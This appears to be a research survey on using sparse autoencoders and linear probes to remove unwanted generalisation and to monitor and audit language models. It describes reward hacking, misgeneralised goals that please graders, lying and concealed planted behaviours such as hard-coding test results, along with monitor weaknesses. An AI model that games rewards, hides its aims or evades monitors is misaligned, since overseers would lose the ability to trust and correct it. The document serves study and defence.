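Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts before the model has learned the wrong lesson. Researchers identify unwanted directions and remove them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. In the biography example, the gradient for the gender weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_g} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, c_g.$$

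Ablation sets $c_g$ to zero on every example, so training never changes $w_g$ and has to raise $w_o$ instead. When the ablation ends, the classifier should still not rely on gender. However, a large network has many more weights and might learn to represent gender in another direction.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Training on insecure code makes this model misaligned on other subjects, and the aim is to let it learn the code without the misalignment. The figures for CAFT seem to come from its original paper, so small differences may reflect the set-up:

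| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder latents | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

(The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. A high score in the last column means that the model learned what its training data taught.)

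CAFT changed how the model generalised without needing examples of good behaviour outside the training task. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, was a better source of directions than the sparse autoencoder. It removed far more of the misalignment, though it reduced task performance slightly more.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to deleting a direction outright, because the model may need it for legitimate parts of the task. GRASP lets the model keep the direction but stops training from adding to its influence. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, finds the dominant component $uv^\top$ of the change in each weight matrix, and discards the fine-tuned model. It then starts again, subtracting from every gradient $g$ the part that lies along this component:

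$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top.$$

Nobody has to name the cue, which would greatly help an auditor who doesn't already suspect one. When the researchers instead found the direction from labelled examples of misaligned answers, misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose again to 3.3% after two. Misalignment similarly returned after Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked 20 latents.

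GRASP's guarantee applies only if the unintended lesson is unlikely, under the original model, to accompany the task. A malicious persona is unlikely to accompany ordinary coding questions, so it dominates the change in the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply when the lesson and the task normally go together. It therefore doesn't cover a model that learns to please graders while being trained to help users, because pleasing graders and helping users usually coincide.

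Their most natural test used real Reddit posts about personal finance, though the researchers selected them so that 70% leaned to the political right. Training on these posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. GRASP does not use a sparse autoencoder.

### Reward models and agents

Any unintended cue that a reward model uses can pass into the model it trains. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that favour one such cue, Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They looked for latents whose activity rose strongly and consistently in the formatted version, and set the top ten to zero.

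This raised the accuracy of six reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content despite misleading style. Overall performance held steady, and the method required no retraining. This is a useful result on models that developers might use in practice.

But formatting is again a surface cue, and most of the latents representing it were in layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model, which reconstructed the reward models' activations well only up to layer 9. A more abstract cue, such as "would convince a grader", would probably be represented in later layers, where these autoencoders were unreliable.

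*BiasReducer* (2026) addresses sycophancy and confidence as well as length. It trains a network much like a sparse autoencoder on the difference between a reward model's activations for preferred and rejected answers. Sparsity alone doesn't determine which latent will represent which attribute, so the method uses labelled examples to assign chosen latents to chosen attributes. This solves the problem of recognising what a latent represents only for the attributes chosen in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to open-ended detection. It finds a pattern in sparse autoencoder latents that marks unreliable preferences, and proposes monitoring for it while the reward model is being used to train another model.

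Work on agents that cheat at coding tasks has tended to use single directions instead of latents. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted a "shortcut" direction from a model before reinforcement learning, from a copy trained without an opportunity to cheat, and from a copy trained with one. The directions from the trained copies had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Researchers can therefore extract a direction before training and keep using it afterwards. But comparing such similar directions wouldn't reveal which copy had learned to cheat, so researchers have to measure how active the direction is while the model works.

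*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tested whether such directions work outside coding. Steering with directions from coding tests greatly reduced reward hacking on 309 tasks in ordinary language, although the researchers used 91 similar tasks to choose the settings and tried new directions tailored to these tasks. Steering towards hacking made the model less honest when it wrote short stories, and steering away made it more honest, but by a smaller amount. An influence across such different situations is more like a goal than anything in the biography experiment, but the researchers knew they were looking for reward hacking.

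### From cues to goals

Marks and colleagues chose their experiment because of a broader worry that training on human ratings may not separate "desirable behaviour" from "overseer approval". An assistant that should do what users want might instead have learned to do what graders reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct without making them correct more often. It classes this as a misspecified goal, because the feedback was an imperfect guide. In goal misgeneralisation, the assistant could learn to please the graders even if they were right about every training example.

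Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't record sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it directly. An honest system gives its best guess about the sunshine, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept as true. If the evaluators are right throughout training, both systems earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest one.

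The theorem doesn't apply to strategies that also examine a model's internals, so in principle a method like SHIFT could help, but Marks expects it to fail in its present form. In his example, one classifier judges whether statements are true, and the other judges whether smart humans think they are true. The two agree on every statement that people can reliably assess. He thinks attribution would find the important latents, but a person couldn't tell a latent for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". Both would be active on the same passages, so they would probably get the same label. A commenter on Marks's post suggests that one possible clue is a latent for how clever the questioner is that affects which answer the model gives.

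The overlap between the two goals creates a further problem. Write $W$ for how well an answer serves the user and $E$ for the grader's error, so that the reward is

$$R = W + E.$$

If the graders are right throughout training, $E = 0$ on every training example. What an auditor could find would then depend on how the model calculates $R$:

- **The model estimates $W$ and adds a separate estimate of $E$.** It shares its latents for $W$ with an honest model, and its latents for $E$ may be inactive throughout training. Attribution on the training data would give those latents a score of zero, so they would never reach the list that a person inspects. Ablating the shared latents would damage an honest model just as much.
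- **The model works out what the grader will see and conclude.** Its latents for the grader's point of view would be active even when the grader is right. Ablating them should change the answers, as ablating the gender latents changed the classifier's.

In the biography experiment, the gender latents were active on at least half of the training examples, so the experiment did not test the method when the latents that would tell the two goals apart are inactive.

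Marks suggests starting with measurement tampering, which resembles the case where the model works from the grader's point of view. In his example, a classifier is meant to judge whether a vault is secure but has learned to predict what the vault's cameras show. This classifier would have to represent the cameras on every input, while one that judged the vault's security would have less need to. He worries that if interpretability tools can't detect this difference, they will work poorly elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark for measurement tampering.

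An auditor would also want to know whether the latents for two goals are separate enough to ablate independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a test for this called targeted probe perturbation. Researchers train a probe for each of several concepts, ablate the latents most relevant to one of them, and check whether only that concept's probe gets worse. However, to train separate probes for what users want and what graders reward, the auditor would need labelled examples on which the two differ, and doesn't have them.

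A goal also affects more decisions than a cue does. The biography classifier makes one decision, and a person could read all 67 of its important latents in an afternoon. An assistant makes many kinds of decision, each with its own circuit. To show that an assistant pursues graders' approval, an auditor would have to find that ablating the same latents brings its reports of test results, its contract summaries and its responses to users' poems closer to what the user wants.

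No published study appears to have used a sparse autoencoder to distinguish an intended goal from a misgeneralised one that arose naturally in a large language model. Anthropic has investigated a naturally occurring language-switching fault in Claude Opus 4.6, but that isn't a competing goal. An intermediate step, proposed in the critique of the biography experiment, would be to apply SHIFT to model organisms that cheat for reward or behave differently once deployed, test whether it can tell them from ordinary models, and compare it with linear probes and crosscoders on the same task.

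## Monitoring a model with features or with linear probes

Recognising misbehaviour that a developer can already describe should be easier than telling two goals apart. A monitor is a program that checks a running model's activity and flags signs of a known problem, such as cheating on a task. A developer can build one from the latents of a sparse autoencoder or by training a linear probe directly on the model's activations. In most direct comparisons so far, probes have done at least as well as monitors built from latents.

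### How the two monitors work

A typical monitor built on latents works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the activation at each token to get the strength of every latent.
2. Pool the strengths over the tokens of a reply, usually by taking the average or the maximum.
3. Pass the pooled strengths to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples of good and bad replies.
4. Raise an alarm if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold.

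If the classifier is a logistic regression, its score is

$$p = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_i u_i \bar z_i\Big),$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the pooled strength of latent $i$, $u_i$ is its learned weight, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A linear probe skips the encoder and uses the pooled activation itself:

$$p = \sigma\big(b + w \cdot \bar h\big).$$

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does, and they usually contain less because of reconstruction error. But they may organise the information better. If a handful of latents match the behaviour, a classifier trained on them has only a handful of weights to learn instead of several thousand. It should then need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in them. A person can also check which latents set off an alarm.

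A linear probe takes much less computation than a sparse autoencoder's encoder. With activations of 5,000 numbers and 65,000 latents, the encoder needs about 325 million multiplications per token and the probe needs 5,000. But a 32-billion-parameter model itself needs roughly 32 billion per token, so the encoder adds only about 1%.

The choice of pooling affects both monitors. Averaging can dilute a signal that appears on only a few tokens, as it probably did in the comparison of concealment with confession. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a single wrongly high value can then cause a false alarm. Suppose a monitor scores each token separately. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token replies will set off an alarm.

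Researchers usually compare monitors by their AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on any threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

### A monitor for reward hacking

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, by Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (March 2026), describes a monitor of this kind. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B using adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. For each model, they trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of replies that exploit the way a task is scored. They trained four more on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking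 data.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,000 latents on each of the last four layers. They rescaled the latents' strengths, compressed them with principal component analysis, and trained a logistic regression to tell whether an activation came from the ordinary adapter or the reward-hacking one. This gives a probability for each token and layer. The monitor averages these probabilities and flags the reply if the average is at least 0.5. The researchers did not train the monitor on the mixed adapters.

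The average probability rose with the share of reward-hacking data, although in Qwen it levelled off. To see whether the alarms corresponded to actual cheating, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the answers. They then calculated F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

The table gives the results for answers without written reasoning:

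| Reward-hacking data in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These F1 scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the answers GPT-4o judged to be cheating. If 80% of an adapter's answers were cheating, a monitor that flagged everything would get 0.89. The perfect scores in the top row are also odd. That adapter was trained only on ordinary instructions, so it presumably produced almost no cheating, and F1 is undefined when there are no hits, misses or false alarms. The 5% row is probably the most encouraging, because a monitor that flagged everything would score badly there if cheating was rare.

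Another weakness is that the training labels recorded which adapter produced an activation, so an honest answer from the reward-hacking adapter counted as cheating. The two training datasets may also differ in tone or subject, and the classifier could have learned those differences. The comparison with GPT-4o makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

The timing of the signal varied between models. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's probability of cheating was highest early on and then declined, whereas Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late when its training included little reward-hacking data and was steadier when it included more. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. Reasoning also strengthened the signal in Llama and Falcon adapters trained with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, but not in the ordinary adapters.

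Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that such a monitor could give early warning, before the user sees an answer. That seems plausible, but they averaged over the whole reasoning or answer before deciding, and didn't measure how accurate an alarm would be after, say, the first 64 tokens. A rule that worked well for Llama would also probably work badly for Qwen.

Most importantly, they did not compare the monitor with a probe on the raw activations. The experiment shows that the activations contain a usable sign of reward hacking, but not that a sparse autoencoder helps to find it. The compression step also mixes the latents, so an operator can't easily see which ones caused an alarm. Plain probes can give early warnings too. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* reports that a linear probe on the activations from a model's reasoning predicted whether its final answer would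 be safe significantly better than any text-based method.

Latents may be more useful for explaining a score than for producing one. *IR³* reconstructs the reward function that a model seems to be following. The last step of this function is linear, $R = w \cdot h + b$, so replacing $h$ with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction splits the reward into one term per latent:

$$R \approx (b + w \cdot b_d) + \sum_i (w \cdot v_i)\, z_i.$$

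Suppose an answer earns a reward of 5, of which 3 comes from a latent for confident tone and 1 from a latent for accuracy. A reviewer could see that the model gets more credit for sounding confident than for being accurate, which the total alone would not show. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies a similar idea to a reward model that scores steps of reasoning. It looks for latents that differ between reward-hacking steps and normal ones, then corrects the scores for their influence.

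### Direct comparisons with linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of monitor on a different task, recognising when a user intends harm. Their training data consisted of 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests taken from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking text innocuous, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were absent from the training data.

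A linear probe outperformed sparse autoencoder latents on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected this on familiar prompts but thought that a few well-chosen latents might generalise better. On activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent fitted even the training data well. A combination of about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap between the best single latent and the probe.

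Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who had checked the autoencoder only on familiar data would have thought the loss was negligible.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the autoencoder may represent those concepts poorly or leave some out. Its latents may also represent accidental patterns in the training data as well as they represent the real signal, in which case choosing a few latents gives no protection against those patterns. Because of this experiment and negative results from other groups, the team gave sparse autoencoder research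 a lower priority but did not abandon it.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks. This led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected the data before the comparison. The linear probe benefited from this correction and might otherwise have generalised less well.

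In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the best of five standard methods using validation data, kept separate from the final test. They then added classifiers built on latents to the options and checked whether the final test score improved. Choosing on validation data matters because trying many autoencoders and reporting the one with the best test score would make the method look better than it is.

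With plenty of data, the validation step picked a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which they thought latents might have an advantage:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | From 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average improvement |
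| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as translations | Often generalised worse than logistic regression |

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase. Nothing in its label indicated that it was specific to English. A deception monitor built on a latent with the same limitation could fail when a model switched language.

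An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for latents when it pooled them over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks. Pooling raised the share of tasks on which latents outperformed baselines that used only the last token from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the baselines also used every token, the share fell to 8.7%. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

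These results apply most directly to the autoencoders available at the time. Performance rose slightly across designs from October 2023 to December 2024, including Matryoshka autoencoders, but the trend was not statistically significant. Most of the tasks also involved detecting properties of a text, which may differ from detecting a model's own deceptive behaviour. Later work on lying is somewhat more favourable to autoencoders. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that latents and raw activations performed similarly for detecting lies by Gemma 2 27B, but similar performance is a weak reason to train an autoencoder for lie detection.

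### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

Probes also have a serious weakness. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on others, using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe about two-thirds of the way through the model. For comparison, the last column shows a probe trained on half of the same test set.

| Lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
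|---|---|---|
| About the model itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

(The comparison probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question, which may also have helped.)

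A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. The probe usually gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie, so reversing its output would have given 0.87. Perhaps the probe had partly learned to detect harmful content, which would be more common in the honest answers here. Whatever the reason, an operator would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse the output.

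Training probes on more varied data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and tested them on agents that were secretly carrying out a side task. In two sets of simulated tasks, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest language-model monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The advantage is small, but the probes take far less compute to run. The results also differ from those of an earlier study, which had found probes ineffective at detecting hidden goals.

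Another approach is to detect the thought processes that different kinds of misbehaviour share. In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) defined 18 "misalignment indicators" and trained linear probes to detect them, using automatically generated conversations. They tested the probes on five kinds of misbehaviour. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as a strong language model acting as judge, and they raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations.

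This generalises much better than the probes for lies did, although with an AUROC of 0.935, a harmless example still outscores a bad one about one time in 15. The indicators also provide some of the readability people hoped to get from latents, since an operator can see which indicators set off an alarm. But the researchers had to choose all 18 in advance, and a model with a misgeneralised goal might show none of them.

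Internal monitors that use features or linear probes can also fail when a model is optimised against them, as Haralambiev (2026) discusses in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of bad transcripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. If it runs on a million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is bad, it will flag 95 bad transcripts and about 10,000 good ones.

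- Of the 100 bad transcripts, it flags 95.
- Of the 999,900 good transcripts, it flags 9,999.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of transcripts that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Even if the monitor caught every bad transcript, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would instead raise that share to about 49%, but showing that a monitor meets this standard takes a lot of data, because 10,000 harmless transcripts would produce only one false alarm on average. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on denials of a hidden goal had 94% detection and 3% false alarms. If one denial in 10,000 were a lie, only 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

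Developers can deal with this by passing flagged transcripts to a slower, more careful check. If that check keeps 90% of the real cases and rejects 99% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag crime fiction, for example, the improvement will be smaller.

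Latents could help at this second stage. A reviewer who saw that the active latents were labelled as crime fiction could deal with the alarm quickly, whereas a probe's score gives no such clue. The reviewer would still have to read the transcript, because the labels are unreliable.

Counting alarms instead of investigating each one doesn't solve the problem either. If the false alarms are independent, their number will vary by about 100 from one batch of a million transcripts to the next, so the 95 real alarms wouldn't stand out. If one transcript in 1,000 were bad, though, there would be about 950 real alarms, and a developer who knew the usual false-alarm rate would notice the increase.

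### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from using sparse autoencoders for the wrong purpose. In the experiments on harmful intent and on the 113 tasks, the researchers tried to detect a concept they had already named. A probe is well suited to this because it is trained on labelled examples and can use all the information in the activation. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are better for discovering concepts the researcher can't name beforehand.

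One of their main examples is a study of why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, found the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful.

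In another of their examples, which is more relevant to alignment, researchers applied the method to human ratings of chatbots' replies. They found that raters often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer could use the method to find unintended patterns in feedback before training a model on that feedback.

Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Once researchers have used a latent to identify a concept, they can look for the concept directly and ignore the latent. For example, if a latent leads them to suspect that only the harmless prompts contain question marks, they can count the question marks. A monitor relies on the latent itself, so every failure of the latent is a missed case or a false alarm.

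The distinction fits the evidence fairly well, but probes can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but was also active on many that a well-known dataset had labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. The researchers then found the same kind of errors using ordinary logistic regression. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent led them to notice that the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop. A linear classifier run over 2.8 million tokens of other text also pointed to punctuation.

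Sparse autoencoders still have some advantages in discovery. Many latents already have labels, and an autoencoder can separate several patterns that a probe would blend into one direction. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the question-mark problem by other means given more time, but they aren't sure they would ever have noticed it using only linear probes.

The argument about unreliable latents also does not account for concepts that the autoencoder leaves out. Researchers can check a concept that a latent suggests and discard it if it is wrong, but they cannot check one that is never suggested. Absorption and differences between training runs make such omissions likely, especially for rare kinds of misbehaviour.

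The concepts in these examples were also "unknown" only in a limited sense. As in OpenAI's search for persona latents, the researchers knew the outcome, such as how much engagement each headline had received, but not which concepts would matter. A developer who has not noticed that their model has misgeneralised has no such outcome to predict.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that critics may consider acting on known concepts the more important problem. That criticism is fair for routine monitoring, because developers can already name much of what they want to catch. Developers can also combine the two methods. They might use latents to find a suspicious pattern, confirm it by reading transcripts, and then train a probe on labelled examples to detect it.

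## Searching for a flaw the auditor has not been told about

An auditor examining a new model often has no labelled misbehaviour to train a probe on and no bad outcome to explain. The auditor may be a person or another language model with access to tools. Researchers plant flaws in models to test whether auditors can find them without being told what they are. In the tests so far, sparse autoencoders have helped find some flaws but have rarely raised an auditor's overall success rate.

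### How an auditor uses latents

A typical search has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts, such as questions about its goals, and pass its activations through a sparse autoencoder.
2. List the latents that are most active, or unusually active, along with their labels.
3. Form a hypothesis about a flaw that would explain them.
4. Test the hypothesis by talking to the model.

In an example from Anthropic, an automated auditor used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's answers. Step 4 matters because a latent's label alone can't show that the model is misbehaving.

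The most active latents are often the least informative, because some are active in almost every conversation. Ranking latents by how much more active they are than usual avoids this, but the auditor then needs a baseline, such as ordinary conversations or an earlier version of the model.

The auditor also sees only the latents that the chosen prompts activate. If a model misbehaves with just one kind of user, prompts that never mention such users may leave the relevant latents inactive.

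### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible, then presenting this as a complete solution.

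The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. The researchers therefore trained every model to hide its behaviour. They used a weaker method, which taught the model to answer without confessing, and a stronger one, which also penalised confessions.

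The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a judge model decided that any guess was right. In one configuration the agent could only talk to the model, and the other 12 each added a tool to conversation. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for 11,648 runs in total.

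With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them looked inside the model. (The researchers first reported about 37% and over 50%. They later found an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.)

The most effective tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools had the audited model write the user's side of a conversation, which exposed a model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. In the text this model wrote, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the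 version trained on conversations, both with the weaker concealment training. Conversation alone rarely revealed the behaviour, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped.

### The results for sparse autoencoders

Access to a sparse autoencoder gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. It helped the agent find some behaviours but made others harder to find.

The tool used an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. It ran the audited model on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 most active latents at each token. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, this would produce 100,000 entries. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents whose labels described grammar or other low-level patterns, and tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme.

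This design probably understates what an autoencoder can do. The agent couldn't run it on prompts of its own, so it could follow up a suspicion only through conversation. The tool also ranked latents by strength, without a baseline. And an autoencoder trained on the original Llama could miss anything the later training added.

The clearest success was on a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. This version had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's list included latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

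If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers chose this example from results on 56 models, so the record of how the agent used the latents is better evidence than the count. The example has two other weaknesses. The model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the threshold for discarding tokens from the autoencoder's list. Other tools also did better on it. Two that generated varied prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) succeeded in 14.

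Success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the second group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than when it could only talk to the model, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

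The harder group is probably a better guide to goal misgeneralisation. A document about PRISM-4's opposition to regulation describes the flaw explicitly, which may strengthen the concepts that an autoencoder has latents for. A model that misgeneralises learns from examples of behaviour, without a written description of what it will do wrong. However, even the harder group learned from examples chosen to show a single flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges more diffusely.

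### Why good evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They told a judge model what the hidden behaviour was and asked whether a tool's output revealed it or would at least point an investigator in the right direction. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers give three reasons:

- **The agent underused the tools.** One tool let it have the model continue raw text with no chat format, which can reveal what the model hides as an assistant. The agent never used this tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a second model generated the prompts automatically, the same technique reliably exposed several behaviours that the agent alone found in only about 15% of runs.
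- **Noisy output distracted it.** One tool steered the model towards honesty, which often made it admit to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads. On the easiest group of models, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower with this tool than with conversation alone.
- **It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.** On the model that hard-codes test results, the autoencoder's list included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for hard-coded answers.

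The third problem seems the most serious for sparse autoencoders. A judge who knows the flaw can see that a latent for programming formats is relevant, but an auditor who doesn't know it faces a long list of equally plausible labels. Even the right label may identify only a subject, not what the model does wrong. "AI regulation" was a useful clue because an auditor can ask a model for its views on AI regulation, but "programming formats" would be just as expected in a model that solves problems honestly.

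Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a more capable agent might use the same evidence better. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The gap also occurs outside interpretability. Summaries from another tool described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the model's hidden behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

The success rate also doesn't account for wrong guesses. The agent makes ten guesses, so even a successful run can include nine wrong ones. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten, and the model might have no serious flaw at all.

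### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that investigates a model by talking to it, using interpretability tools and searching its training data. Anthropic tested whether the agent could find the hidden aim of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how this model acquired its aim. It was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to do more than list the model's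 odd habits and must discover that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models.

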